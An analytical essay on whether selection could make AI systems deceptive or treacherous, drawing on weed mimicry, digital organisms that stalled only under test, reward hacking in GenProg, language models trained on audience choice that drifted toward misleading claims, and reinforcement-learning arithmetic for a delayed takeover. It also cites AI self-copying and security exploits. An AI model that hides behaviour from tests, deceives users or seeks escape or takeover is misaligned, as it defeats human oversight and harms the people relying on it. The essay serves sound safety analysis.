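The dispute reached the journal *PNAS* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) in April 2026, in a paper by the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI and robotics researcher Steels. *Evolvable AI* warns about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

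In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry treats these as new names for domestication and going feral. He also credits the three with useful examples of domesticated evolution, such as methods that improve models or their prompts through repeated rounds of variation and selection. The two sides therefore agree on how to distinguish domesticated from feral evolution, but disagree on how safe the domesticated kind is.

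Müller and his co-authors object that AI developers select for a trait that could weaken human control, while animal breeders mostly have not. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their argument. Breeding a cow to give twice as much milk doesn't make it better at opening gates. AI developers select for cognitive ability, as measured by benchmarks (standard tests of performance), and a more capable system may also be better at deceiving people and escaping their control.

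I find this the most persuasive objection to the domestication analogy, because it doesn't require anyone to want dangerous AI. Breeders could get what they asked for and lose control as a result. But the objection is more about what a system can do than what it is inclined to do. Border collies are among the cleverest dogs and the easiest to train. Breeders can select for both ability and obedience if they can measure both, so much depends on whether AI developers can measure obedience as well as they measure ability.

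The three also warn that evolved systems can be dangerous without being intelligent. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates its mammalian hosts with no intelligence. Rabies evolved without a breeder, so it illustrates the danger of an ecosystem scenario but is weak evidence about breeder scenarios. The three want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete because they think imperfect control selects for systems that can escape it.

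Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (May 2026) is a reply for general readers. It accepts that people who worry about AI should take Darwinian evolution seriously, but places us further from the dangerous scenario than the three scientists do. Boudry says in *What Does AI Want?* that he also condensed his arguments into a commentary for *PNAS*.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appeared on 2 July. In it, the scientists note that Boudry agrees with them about the danger of uncontrolled evolution. He thinks they overstate how close it is, and he proposes that deception in AI emerges from training instead of evolving. They respond that deceptive systems gain leverage over people either way, and that this could help the systems begin to reproduce.

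Their main argument about breeding is that evaluation will inevitably be "phenotypic". A phenotype is an organism's observable traits, and breeders likewise judge a complex system by what they can observe it doing. They may then miss a catastrophic failure that happens very rarely. For example, if a system fails badly in one of every 100,000 conversations, a developer who tests it on 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure. Customers who hold a million conversations a day with it will encounter about ten failures daily. More testing helps catch failures like these, but not failures that occur only in circumstances the tests never create.

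Müller and colleagues add that usefulness trades off against control. A system that asks permission before every step is easy to supervise but tedious to use. Breeders may therefore choose less control even when they know exactly what they are giving up.

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and exploited security holes to make unauthorised copies, to indicate how close the danger is. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities. An ecosystem scenario would also require the copies to vary, pass on their differences and survive at different rates, without people bringing them back under control. The experiments make going feral technically more plausible than it used to be, but they aren't evidence that a feral population is evolving.

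*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants go feral, notes that domestication can leave an organism poorly suited to life in the wild. Some domesticated species survive there anyway, and sometimes cause people great frustration. Escape might be harder for an AI model that needs expensive hardware than for a pig, but relying on that would be unwise as hardware gets cheaper.

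Müller and colleagues end their argument about timing with an appeal to precaution. They hold that when the collapse of society is within the range of expert opinion, people should act on the worst outcome in that range. This is an argument about what to do under uncertainty, so someone could accept it and still agree with Boudry that the danger is distant. They also cite the "converging intuition" of several experts, which is a little awkward because they describe the threat in their letter's full title as too grave to leave to intuition.

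A week later, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed a way to make the shared distinction easier to use. They want regulators to check an AI system and its surroundings for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something changes them, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
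- Some pressure favours certain versions, whether from benchmarks, the market or evading controls.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computing services.

The list shows how domestication could weaken gradually. Rana and Singh describe an agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. A human may still have decided to release that agent, but no human chose the individual changes. Rana and Singh recommend that developers keep records of each system's lineage, so that people can at least trace what descended from what. Boudry and Friederich would say that an intelligent agent choosing its own changes isn't blind selection either. That is true, but the foresight then belongs to the AI, and humans may not share its aims.

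### Many breeders with partial sight

A market has many breeders, and they don't agree about what they want. If humans decide which systems to copy, the systems are domesticated by definition, however many humans are involved. But a group of breeders can fail to do something that each of them wants done.

Suppose 10% of systems have a dangerous trait that makes them 10% more successful. Careful buyers inspect the systems they use in every round, and catch and remove 20% of those with the trait. Other buyers don't inspect. If systems with the trait are spread evenly across the market, each round multiplies the ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it by 1.1 × (1 − 0.2 × the share of buyers who inspect).

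| Buyers who inspect | Odds multiplier per round | Carriers after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.88 | Almost none |
| 75% | 0.935 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.99 | 3.9% |
| 40% | 1.012 | 27% |
| 25% | 1.045 | 90% |

Every buyer in this market is human, so the systems are domesticated in every row, but the trait nearly disappears in some rows and takes over in others. The outcome changes when about 45% of buyers inspect.

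Better inspections shift the turning point. If everyone inspected but caught only 5% of carriers, the result would be the same as in the bottom row, where a quarter of buyers catch 20%, because a carrier that passes inspection spreads as easily as one that was never inspected. The numbers are invented, and they leave out that people with foresight can improve the test once they have found a few carriers, which is the most useful thing they can do. They also leave out that careless buyers may form a separate market, where the trait would grow by the full 10% a round.

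Boudry and Friederich are right that Hendrycks can't conclude that competition will produce selfish AI without saying who does the selecting and by what standard. Human selectors can use foresight to correct a dangerous trend, which blind selection can't do, but their argument doesn't show that people will use it well enough. The hundredth generation of a domesticated system may be no safer than the first if the people selecting it can't detect the dangerous trait, or if they detect it but keep buying the system because it is 10% better.

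## What selection can and cannot conceal

In the market with careful and careless buyers, inspections caught 20% of the dangerous systems in every round. That figure probably wouldn't stay at 20%. Inspectors remove the systems they catch and the rest get copied, so if some dangerous systems are harder to spot than others, they will make up a growing share of the dangerous systems that remain.

How much this matters for the treacherous turn depends on what gets hidden. "Deception" can mean hiding a present harm, as when a dairy waters down its milk, or hiding an intention to do harm later, as when an accountant keeps honest books for ten years so that he can empty the accounts in the eleventh. Competition between dairies can easily spread watered milk, because it costs less to produce and customers who can't taste the difference keep buying it. Competition doesn't reward the accountant's plan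 in the same way, because it earns him nothing until the eleventh year.

Removing visible harm leaves hidden harm behind. Suppose a rice farmer pulls up 90% of the ordinary weeds in a field each season, but only 30% of the weeds that look like rice. An ordinary weed has a 10% chance of surviving and a lookalike has a 70% chance, so the ratio of lookalikes to ordinary weeds grows sevenfold each season. If the field starts with one lookalike for every thousand ordinary weeds, lookalikes make up about a quarter of the weeds after three seasons and 71% after four.

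Weeding harder by the same method raises the lookalikes' share faster. If the farmer pulls up 99% of the ordinary weeds and still only 30% of the lookalikes, lookalikes make up 83% of the weeds after two seasons. The field looks cleaner than before, but the farmer can't see most of the weeds left in it.

### Barnyard grass

Something like this seems to have happened in China, though over hundreds of generations. Barnyard grass usually sprawls along the ground and has red stems, but some strains grow upright and have green stems, like rice. In the 1930s the Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed that weeds come to resemble crops through adaptive evolution. McElroy, in *Vavilovian Mimicry*, divides the process into a model (the crop), a mimic (the weed) and an operator that tells them apart, which may be a human, an animal or a machine. Here the operators were farmers, who selected for weeds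 that look like rice without intending to.

Genetic evidence came from a team that included Longjiang Fan and Kenneth Olsen. The team sequenced 328 samples of barnyard grass from the Yangtze basin and sorted them into mimics, non-mimics and a mixed group, according to Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019). The lab also grew the weeds to see what they looked like. It planted more than 800 samples in an experimental paddy in 2017, with three replicates of each, and repeated the trial with about 250 of them the next year, according to *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, a first-hand account of the project.

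The mimics had less genetic diversity than the non-mimics and showed signs of a bottleneck, a period in which few plants left descendants. One would expect this if farmers had been pulling most of them up. The two groups separated about 1,000 years ago. Zhejiang University's *F1000Prime recommends ZJU paper as being of special significance in its field* (2019) reports that 87 genes in the parts of the genome under selection probably affect the plant's shape. One of them, LAZY1, controls the angle at which side shoots grow, and a narrow angle makes a young weed look like a rice seedling.

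The date fits the history in Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*, which says that farmers may have weeded more intensively under the Song dynasty because the population was growing fast and a new, quick-maturing rice allowed two harvests a year. Still, the genetic data are better evidence that selection changed the plants than that hand weeding was the reason. Upright growth might also help a weed reach the light in a crowded paddy, though it is harder to see another benefit of green stems.

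A comparison with the United States also points to hand weeding. Common barnyard grass is a serious weed there, but the mimic has never become widespread in the country's main rice region, the southern Mississippi valley. Olsen suspects that this is because American farmers use machines, which don't distinguish weeds by appearance. His explanation is speculative, but it is what Vavilov's idea would predict.

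The mimic already harms the rice around it by competing with it, and its disguise hides that harm. The disguise also benefits the mimic quickly, because only plants that escape the farmer's weeding set seed.

We should expect selection to produce a disguise only where survival depends on going unrecognized, and the form of the disguise depends on how the selector works. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* describes false flax, a weed that resembles cultivated flax in appearance, ripening time and seed size. It also mentions weeds that have evolved herbicide resistance. Resistance involves no disguise, because a herbicide kills any vulnerable plant, whatever it looks like. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* raises the possibility that barnyard grass is now losing its disguise in fields where farmers spray herbicide.

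### Programs that behaved differently under test

Barnyard grass looks like rice whether or not anyone is watching. A treacherous AI would need to behave well during tests and differently elsewhere. Selection has also produced this kind of behaviour, in programs too simple to understand what a test is.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers who evolve computer programs. In one, Charles Ofria of Michigan State University was working with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with a high mutation rate, and further gains in speed would have confused the results. He therefore set the system to pause at every mutation, time the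 mutant in a separate test environment, and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

Copying rates stayed level for a while and then started to rise. Ofria discovered that his test environment always supplied the same inputs. The population had come to consist of organisms that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so in the test they appeared not to replicate at all. In the main population, where the inputs were different, they copied themselves faster than ever.

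Ofria responded by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution that organisms met in the main population, so the inputs no longer distinguished the test from normal conditions. This slowed the trend but didn't stop it. Organisms now performed the useful tasks at random, only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster afterward. The system tested only new mutants, so the organism's exact copies weren't tested.

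Ofria finally solved the problem by no longer relying on the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. An organism could no longer gain by replicating slowly in the test, because it was now judged by its speed in the main population.

These organisms did no harm, but they concealed the trait that Ofria was trying to remove. Fast copying was an advantage as soon as an organism returned to the main population. The stalling is harder to explain, because a mutant that stalled on the test inputs but copied itself at the ordinary speed elsewhere would have gained nothing at first. Stalling would help only once a descendant that had inherited it also became faster, and so needed it to pass the test. Lehman and colleagues don't report the order of the mutations, and a single mutation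 may have caused both the stalling and the faster copying. If the stalling came first, it must have lasted by luck, as a neutral trait can, and then spread along with the speed it concealed. Selection therefore doesn't favour a means of concealment until there is something to conceal, though one can appear earlier by chance.

This evidence is anecdotal. Lehman and colleagues don't say how many times the experiment ran or how often the organisms beat the test, and they chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising. The story shows that selection without foresight can produce test-dependent behaviour, but we can't tell from it how often this happens.

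Other stories in the collection suggest that misleading test results, at least, are common. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving it, scoring each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When researchers gave it a broken sorting program, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. When they limited how much processor time a program could use, it produced programs that slept forever.

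In another experiment, a program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring system then gave perfect marks to that program and all its rivals. Selection could not have favoured the program over its rivals in that round, because they all received the same marks. But the scores could no longer separate working programs from broken ones, which is arguably worse than one program cheating. The researchers eventually closed all of these loopholes by changing the scoring or forbidding certain behaviour.

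Functional deception may arise even in simple systems. *After 150 years of watching* discusses experiments in which Dario Floreano and his colleagues evolved simple communication in robots, where deceptive strategies could also emerge.

### Language models that compete for an audience

Commercial AI systems face a different kind of selection, by customers, voters and readers who choose what appeals to them and often can't check whether it is true. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts based on news articles. In each setting, the prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source material.

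Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters. For each product, candidate or article, the model under training wrote two messages, and each audience member picked one and explained why. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. The simpler method discarded the message that fewer audience members preferred and trained the model to imitate the other, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what audience members would think of the two messages.

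In each setting, El and Zou trained models on 1,024 products, candidates or articles and evaluated them on another 1,024. To measure success, they had the trained and untrained models compete for the same kind of simulated audience, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. To measure deception, they had GPT-4o compare each message with its source.

| Setting and what GPT-4o looked for | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
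|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, the model became both more successful and more misleading. In the sixth, Llama's social media posts became more accurate. El and Zou also found that both models used more populist language in the campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more in the posts.

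Some of the false claims are what one would expect from a pushy salesman. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention what the case was made of. After training on choices alone, the pitch included a claim of "high-quality materials", and after training with text feedback it included a claim of soft, flexible silicone, which the product description never mentions.

The trade-off between competitive success and honesty is less tidy than El and Zou's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain in sales increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The figures for elections come from two different models. The largest figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is correctly paired with a 7.5-point gain in engagement,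 but the increase amounts to GPT-4o flagging about three more posts in every hundred.

The reported 14% rise in Llama's misleading sales pitches may not be real. GPT-4o graded each set of pitches three times, and in two runs it flagged 2.54% both before and after training. Nearly all of the rise comes from the remaining run, in which GPT-4o happened to flag unusually few of the untrained model's pitches.

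The deception also probably caused little of the success. If every additional misleading pitch had won all its contests instead of half, Llama's win rate in the sales setting would have risen by about 0.16 percentage points, but it actually rose by 5.9. For Qwen on social media, the same assumption would account for 1.6 points of the 7.5-point gain. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps livelier or more confident writing, and such writing may contain more invented details. GPT-4o may have missed subtler falsehoods, in which case deception could have contributed more. Otherwise, this looks like the market of arithmetic agents, where accuracy fell because selection favoured brevity.

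The measures are crude. In the election and social media tasks, "disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim absent from the source, so the measure would include a true statistic from elsewhere and miss a lie without numbers. When people checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels, they agreed with 88.

The simulated audience also makes the results harder to apply to real markets. Its members came from a dataset of personas that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections again increased. But on average, disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. On social media, disinformation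 fell in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

El and Zou tested one of their models on people. They showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to 38 participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. That is almost the same as its win rate in the simulation, so at least some of the persuasiveness carries over to humans. We can't tell from this test whether the participants were responding to anything false.

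Nobody in the simulation ever received the watch case, which is a more important difference from a real market. Real customers return products, write bad reviews and sometimes sue. In the experiment, evaluation ended as soon as the customer chose, so a false claim could bring in a sale without any later penalty. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabricated claims, which could reduce the effect. The experiment is therefore most relevant to markets where customers discover false claims late or never.

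### Why this doesn't prepare a betrayal

In all three cases, the hidden behavior was already happening. The weeds were taking space from rice, the organisms were copying themselves quickly and the sales pitches contained false claims. Where concealment helped a variant spread, it did so by protecting behavior that benefited the variant at the time. A disposition to do harm in ten years provides no such benefit for concealment to protect, so the arithmetic of latent traits still applies to it.

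Barnyard grass may seem to be an exception because it looks harmless while it is weak and does its damage later, much like a treacherous turn, but selection has shaped this pattern over many generations. The disguise is best in seedlings, which are easy to pull up, and by the time the plant is fully grown it has already competed with the rice for most of a season. Plants that complete this cycle leave more seed. A permanent seizure of control would have no earlier successes for selection to act on.

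If AI systems that behave differently under test spread because this lets them cut corners now, a system that later formed a hostile plan would already be able to pass the tests. The plan itself would have to come from something other than this selection, such as a system that hides its aims on purpose.

### Whether hidden present harm is enough

Someone worried about AI could accept all of this and still argue that catastrophe doesn't require a later betrayal. Suppose two companies sell software for running power grids, and over the years both grids become too complicated for human operators to take over in an emergency. One company's software reports this honestly. The other's produces reassuring summaries that leave the operators feeling in charge, and it wins more contracts. The operators who rely on those summaries have already lost control without knowing it. If the same thing happens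 in banking, logistics and defence, people could permanently lose control without any system having waited for a chance to betray them.

Müller and colleagues raised a similar worry in writing about deception and leverage. The four-step argument cannot resolve it, because this kind of deception brings an immediate benefit.

Hidden harm does have some natural limits. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, which models how deception evolves among individuals that cooperate only with cooperators, points to the standard result that dishonest signals can exist only alongside honest ones. If most sales pitches were false, customers would stop believing them and lying would no longer pay. Barnyard grass has grown hidden among the rice in paddies for about a thousand years without ending rice farming. Farmers who missed the individual weeds would still notice a bad harvest. Both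 limits depend on people eventually noticing that something is wrong, and they may never notice a slow social trend.

Boudry argues instead that developers retrain their models when they find deception. He accepts that blind evolution can produce functional deception without any intention, but doesn't think this is happening in today's language models. Deceptiveness would have to help the models succeed, and he thinks it currently hurts them, because AI labs invariably select against it in the next release. He cites a post by Will Rinehart, who argues that models have scored better on alignment tests over time and that competition has encouraged companies to build better alignment tools.

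This reply is strong when developers find the deception. Ofria eventually stopped his organisms from deceiving him, and the researchers who used GenProg closed the loopholes it had exploited.

But retraining a model against the deception that developers have found is a lot like weeding by hand. Better scores on alignment tests could mean that models have become more honest, or that training has removed only the kinds of dishonesty the tests detect. Developers can't tell which from the scores alone. Ofria's organisms passed his tests too, and he realised that something was wrong only because he was also watching how fast the main population replicated. Developers likewise need evidence of how their systems behave in use. And "invariably" is a strong word for a pattern that we can observe only when a lab has noticed the problem.

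In a later essay, Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone. A moth with misleading wing patterns doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes become more common if the trick works. A chatbot's future propagation, he says, doesn't depend on whether the user believes it. That may be true of a model that nobody updates in response to its conversations, but it isn't true of the models in El and Zou's experiment, where only messages that won over the audience shaped the trained model. Any company that trains its models on sales or engagement creates the same kind of feedback.

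Such a company also has less reason than an AI lab to look for deception. As El and Zou point out, misleading advertising usually harms the public rather than the company, unless a court holds the company liable. When they tried to train one of OpenAI's models on their election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, but they found no comparable barrier for the sales or social media tasks.

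Boudry would reply that this is still domesticated evolution. He compares AI systems bred for engagement to cigarettes that tobacco companies design to be addictive, where the harm comes from human motives such as profit. He seems right about who is in control. But nobody in El and Zou's experiment asked for false claims, and the prompts included instructions to stick to the facts. A retailer that trained its sales model this way would see its sales rise, and might never learn that the model was deceiving customers and needed retraining.

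## Waiting for a decisive moment and acting together

El and Zou's sales models got their reward as soon as the audience chose a message. A treacherous turn brings a reward only at the end, after a long stretch of good behaviour. Competition can still favour such waiting if the reward arrives within the evaluation window.

### Rewards that arrive late

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely in the next run. The score for a run is usually a discounted sum of rewards:

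G = Σγᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 is worth 0.95 if it comes one step later and about 0.60 if it comes ten steps later.

Suppose a system has two chances to betray its users. It can do so at step 0 for a reward of 5, or at step 10 for a reward of 20, and either betrayal ends the run. It earns 1 for each of the ten steps (0 to 9) on which it cooperates. Betraying at once is worth 5. Waiting is worth

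(1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹) + 20 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 8.03 + 11.97 = 20

Training on these rewards strongly favours the system that waits to betray. But if every run stops after five steps, that system earns only about 4.5, and training favours immediate betrayal instead.

| Length of run | Betray at step 0 | Wait for step 10 | Never betray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5 | 4.52 | 4.52 |
| 10 steps | 5 | 8.03 | 8.03 |
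| 11 steps | 5 | 20.00 | 8.62 |

In the ten-step run, the patient traitor and the honest system earn the same, so training does not favor either. With one more step, the run includes the betrayal, and the traitor earns more than twice as much as the honest system.

The discount factor has a similar effect to the window. If γ is below about 0.75, immediate betrayal wins even in the eleven-step run, because a reward ten steps away is worth so little.

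The program doesn't need to foresee step 10 for this to happen, but some earlier run must have reached it. If a program faced a temptation at every step and decided by tossing a coin, only one run in 1,024 would last until step 10. Training can work despite these odds because a failed run wastes little and the next one starts afresh. This is compatible with Elster's view that selection cannot wait, since he was thinking of rewards that nothing has yet received.

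Companies face windows of very different lengths. A market stall that loses money for six months usually closes, but investors can lengthen a software company's window by paying now for profits they expect later. With the numbers above, an investor who was certain of receiving the 20 at step 10 would pay up to about 12 for it today, and one who thought it had a 50% chance would pay up to about 6. That money keeps the company in business until then, so expected profits can affect which companies survive today.

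However, investors provide money on the basis of a forecast, whether or not it turns out to be right. They also pay only for results that they can imagine and expect to share in. They might well fund a company that sells below cost until its rivals close and then raises its prices, which is in a sense waiting for a decisive moment. But a hidden disposition in the company's AI system to seize control from everybody, including the investors, would add nothing to the share price, because nobody has forecast it. If somebody did forecast it and paid for it anyway, that person would have planned the catastrophe, so it would not be a case of selection without foresight.

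### Bacteria that wait for numbers

Bacteria are the hardest case for the four-step argument. Many disease-causing species hold back until there are enough of them to overwhelm the host and then attack together, using a mechanism called quorum sensing. They do this without a brain or any picture of the future.

It works through a chemical signal called an autoinducer. *Light-Based Anti-Biofilm and Antibacterial Strategies* sets out the main steps:

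1. Each cell makes a small amount of the signal all the time.
2. The signal builds up as the cells multiply, so its concentration reflects how crowded they are.
3. The build-up starts a positive feedback loop, in which the signal causes cells to make more of it.
4. Above a critical concentration, the signal activates receptors that switch a set of genes on or off across the population.

In many pathogens, those genes control virulence factors, the toxins and other products that help bacteria to colonise a host. According to *Communication between Bacteria and Their Hosts*, virulence factors tend to alert the immune system, which may wipe out a few cells that produce them early. A large population has a better chance of surviving the response. The feedback also makes the change abrupt, and *Phytochemical Quorum-Sensing Inhibitors Against Bacterial Pathogens* describes the system as built for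 sudden, population-wide switches.

If premise 3 means that waiting, coordination and good timing cannot arise without a planner, quorum sensing is a counterexample. Selection can produce all three, and can even keep a weapon hidden until it is useful.

Selection can favor waiting without foresight because bacteria have infected hosts a vast number of times. Suppose that bacteria that attack early infect a new host 1% of the time, and bacteria that wait do so 20% of the time. The ratio of waiters to early attackers then grows twentyfold with each round of infections. Even if waiters start at one in a million, they outnumber early attackers after five rounds. These percentages are invented, but any large, repeated advantage would have a similar effect.

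There is some direct evidence that quorum sensing helps bacteria compete. Biologists first observed it in *Vibrio fischeri*, a glowing bacterium that lives in the light organs of squid. *Erwinia carotovora Quorum Sensing System Regulates Host-Specific Virulence Factors and Development Delay* notes that *V. fischeri* mutants with a faulty quorum-sensing system persist less well in the squid, and that other strains outcompete them. Selection can act against these mutants each time the bacteria colonise a squid.

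A bacterium also gives up less by waiting than a traitor would. According to *Microbial Biofilm as a Smart Material*, bacteria use quorum sensing to time the production of things that help only at high density. A lone cell that glowed would use energy on light too faint to matter, so it loses nothing by staying dark. A traitor that waits for a decisive moment may have to pass up smaller thefts that would have succeeded.

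The bacterium doesn't need to work out when it is strong enough either, because selection has already set the threshold. Cells that switched at too low a density tended to die, so they left fewer descendants than cells that switched at a better one. The threshold therefore reflects past encounters with immune systems. If a host developed a much stronger defence, the old threshold would be too low until enough bacteria had died for selection to raise it.

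Quorum sensing has limits even among bacteria. A cell can save energy by using its neighbours' products without making any itself, and *Antimicrobial Strategies in the Era of Resistance* lists this cheating among the pressures against cooperation. Some bacteria also don't need large numbers to infect a host. *Immune Subversion and Quorum-Sensing Shape the Variation in Infectious Dose* (Gama, Abby and colleagues, 2012) found that the dose needed to infect a person varies by more than ten orders of magnitude between pathogens. Those that need only a few cells tend to be able to kill the immune cells that would eat them, or to survive inside them. Restraint can also serve purposes other than waiting for numbers. *Erwinia carotovora*, a plant pathogen that infects fruit-fly larvae, uses quorum sensing to control a gene that delays the larvae's development. Too much of the gene's product eventually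 kills the larvae, so the control may keep them alive while the bacteria use them.

### An event with no history

A permanent takeover by AI would be the first of its kind, and nobody would get a second try at preventing it. In the infection example, this is like stopping before the first round, when those that wait are still one in a million, however large their advantage would have been. Selection has not set a threshold for when to strike, because no system has yet struck too early, or struck at the right time and left descendants.

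A treacherous turn might still happen if a system learned a habit from many small betrayals and applied it to a large one, or if a dangerous variant arose by chance and needed to succeed only once.

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to buy parts from thousands of suppliers and scores it on the money it saves. The agent pays promptly while it needs a supplier, because suppliers stop delivering to customers who cheat them. It underpays on the last order if the supplier is too small to sue. After thousands of contracts, the agent may have learned a general rule to cheat whenever the other side can no longer retaliate. This is close to the rule behind a treacherous turn, and it applies equally to governments.

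Simple programs transfer such habits poorly to new situations. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, trained pairs of pricing programs until each pair learned to keep prices high, then gave every program a new partner. The extra profit from high prices fell from 85% of the possible maximum to about 20%. Profits recovered quickly, and the programs settled in less than a tenth of the time they had first needed, but this still took thousands of rounds, which a one-time event would not provide. A survey, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), also reports that learned cooperation breaks down when researchers move the programs from their training environment to the market.

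These programs store a separate score for each combination of past prices, so they have little basis for generalising. Language models start with much broader knowledge and can often handle a market they were never trained on. The failure of simple programs to transfer a habit is therefore weak evidence about language models.

A more general obstacle is that an agent that cheats whenever cheating is safe reveals the habit early. The purchasing agent cheats small suppliers this year, long before it could cheat everyone. Each victim could alert the company or its other suppliers. This safeguard is imperfect because the agent cheats those who can't retaliate, and they may also find it hardest to get anyone's attention. To stay hidden, the agent would need to have learned to pass up small, safe gains for a much larger one. It could learn this, but only if its training had included many small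 betrayals that followed the same pattern.

The second route does not depend on selection favouring any trait, because a single success would be enough for a permanent takeover, whereas selection spreads a trait only through many successes. Suppose each of the four requirements of a treacherous turn appeared independently in 1% of AI variants. One variant in 100 million would then have all four, and a population of three million would have about a 3% chance of containing one. If each appeared in 10% of variants, the same population would contain about 300. Nobody knows the real percentages, and the combination would be more common if the requirements tended to occur together.

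A variant with all the right dispositions would still need power. Most models have few users and no access to anything important, and a new variant has no more access than its relatives. It could gain access by luck, or by being part of a product that people like for reasons unrelated to those dispositions.

A simpler variant might strike at random, without recognising the decisive moment. If each strike had a 1% chance of coming when humans couldn't stop it, the first would almost certainly fail and give people a warning. But after a hundred strikes, the chance that at least one had succeeded would be about 63%, assuming nobody had learned from the failures. Competition never favours the strikes themselves, but it can increase their number by producing more variants and giving them more access.

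This route does not refute the four-step argument, but that would be little protection against a lucky variant. Protection would have to come from people noticing the failed strikes and responding to them.

### How two programs can fix a price

A turn that involved many systems would also require them to act together, which they could do without a plan. Economists have known for decades, for example, that rival sellers can keep prices high without an agreement, as long as each expects the others to respond to a price cut.

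The reason is again a delayed reward. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round while prices are high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 that round, but from then on both charge the competitive price and earn 5. Keeping the price high forever is worth 10/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, in the same role as γ above. Undercutting is worth 15 + 5δ/(1 − δ). High prices are therefore worth keeping if

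δ ≥ (15 − 10)/(15 − 5) = 0.5

A seller that cares less about later rounds should undercut.

Calvano and his co-authors wanted to know whether programs could discover this for themselves. They used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of scores for each action in each situation. In their main setup there were two sellers and 15 possible prices, and each program remembered only the two prices from the previous round. That gives 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each round, a program updates one of them:

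new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + δ × best score in the next situation)

The learning rate α determines how fast new results replace old ones, and δ was 0.95. The last term lets later profits affect today's choice without foresight, because the "best score" only records what followed in earlier rounds. The program has no model of the market or its rival, and it doesn't plan.

The programs started by choosing prices at random, then relied more and more on their scores. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and a session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

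Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means that the two sellers did as well as a monopolist. Δ came out between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning settings. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

To find out why the programs didn't undercut each other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its own price in the next round, and the two usually returned to their earlier prices within five to seven rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting temporarily, which made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3–4% on average.

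Shortening the window removed most of the effect. With δ at 0.35, Δ fell to 16%, and up to about 12 points of that could come from the coarse list of available prices. Programs with no memory, which could not punish anyone, also made only modest extra profits. Adding sellers reduced Δ to 64% with three and 56% with four.

The result is less general than it first appeared. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* cites work in which Q-learning programs that explore enough do not collude, and it finds little evidence that sellers commonly use Q-learning. Programs that did collude typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to do so, although *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster in some runs.

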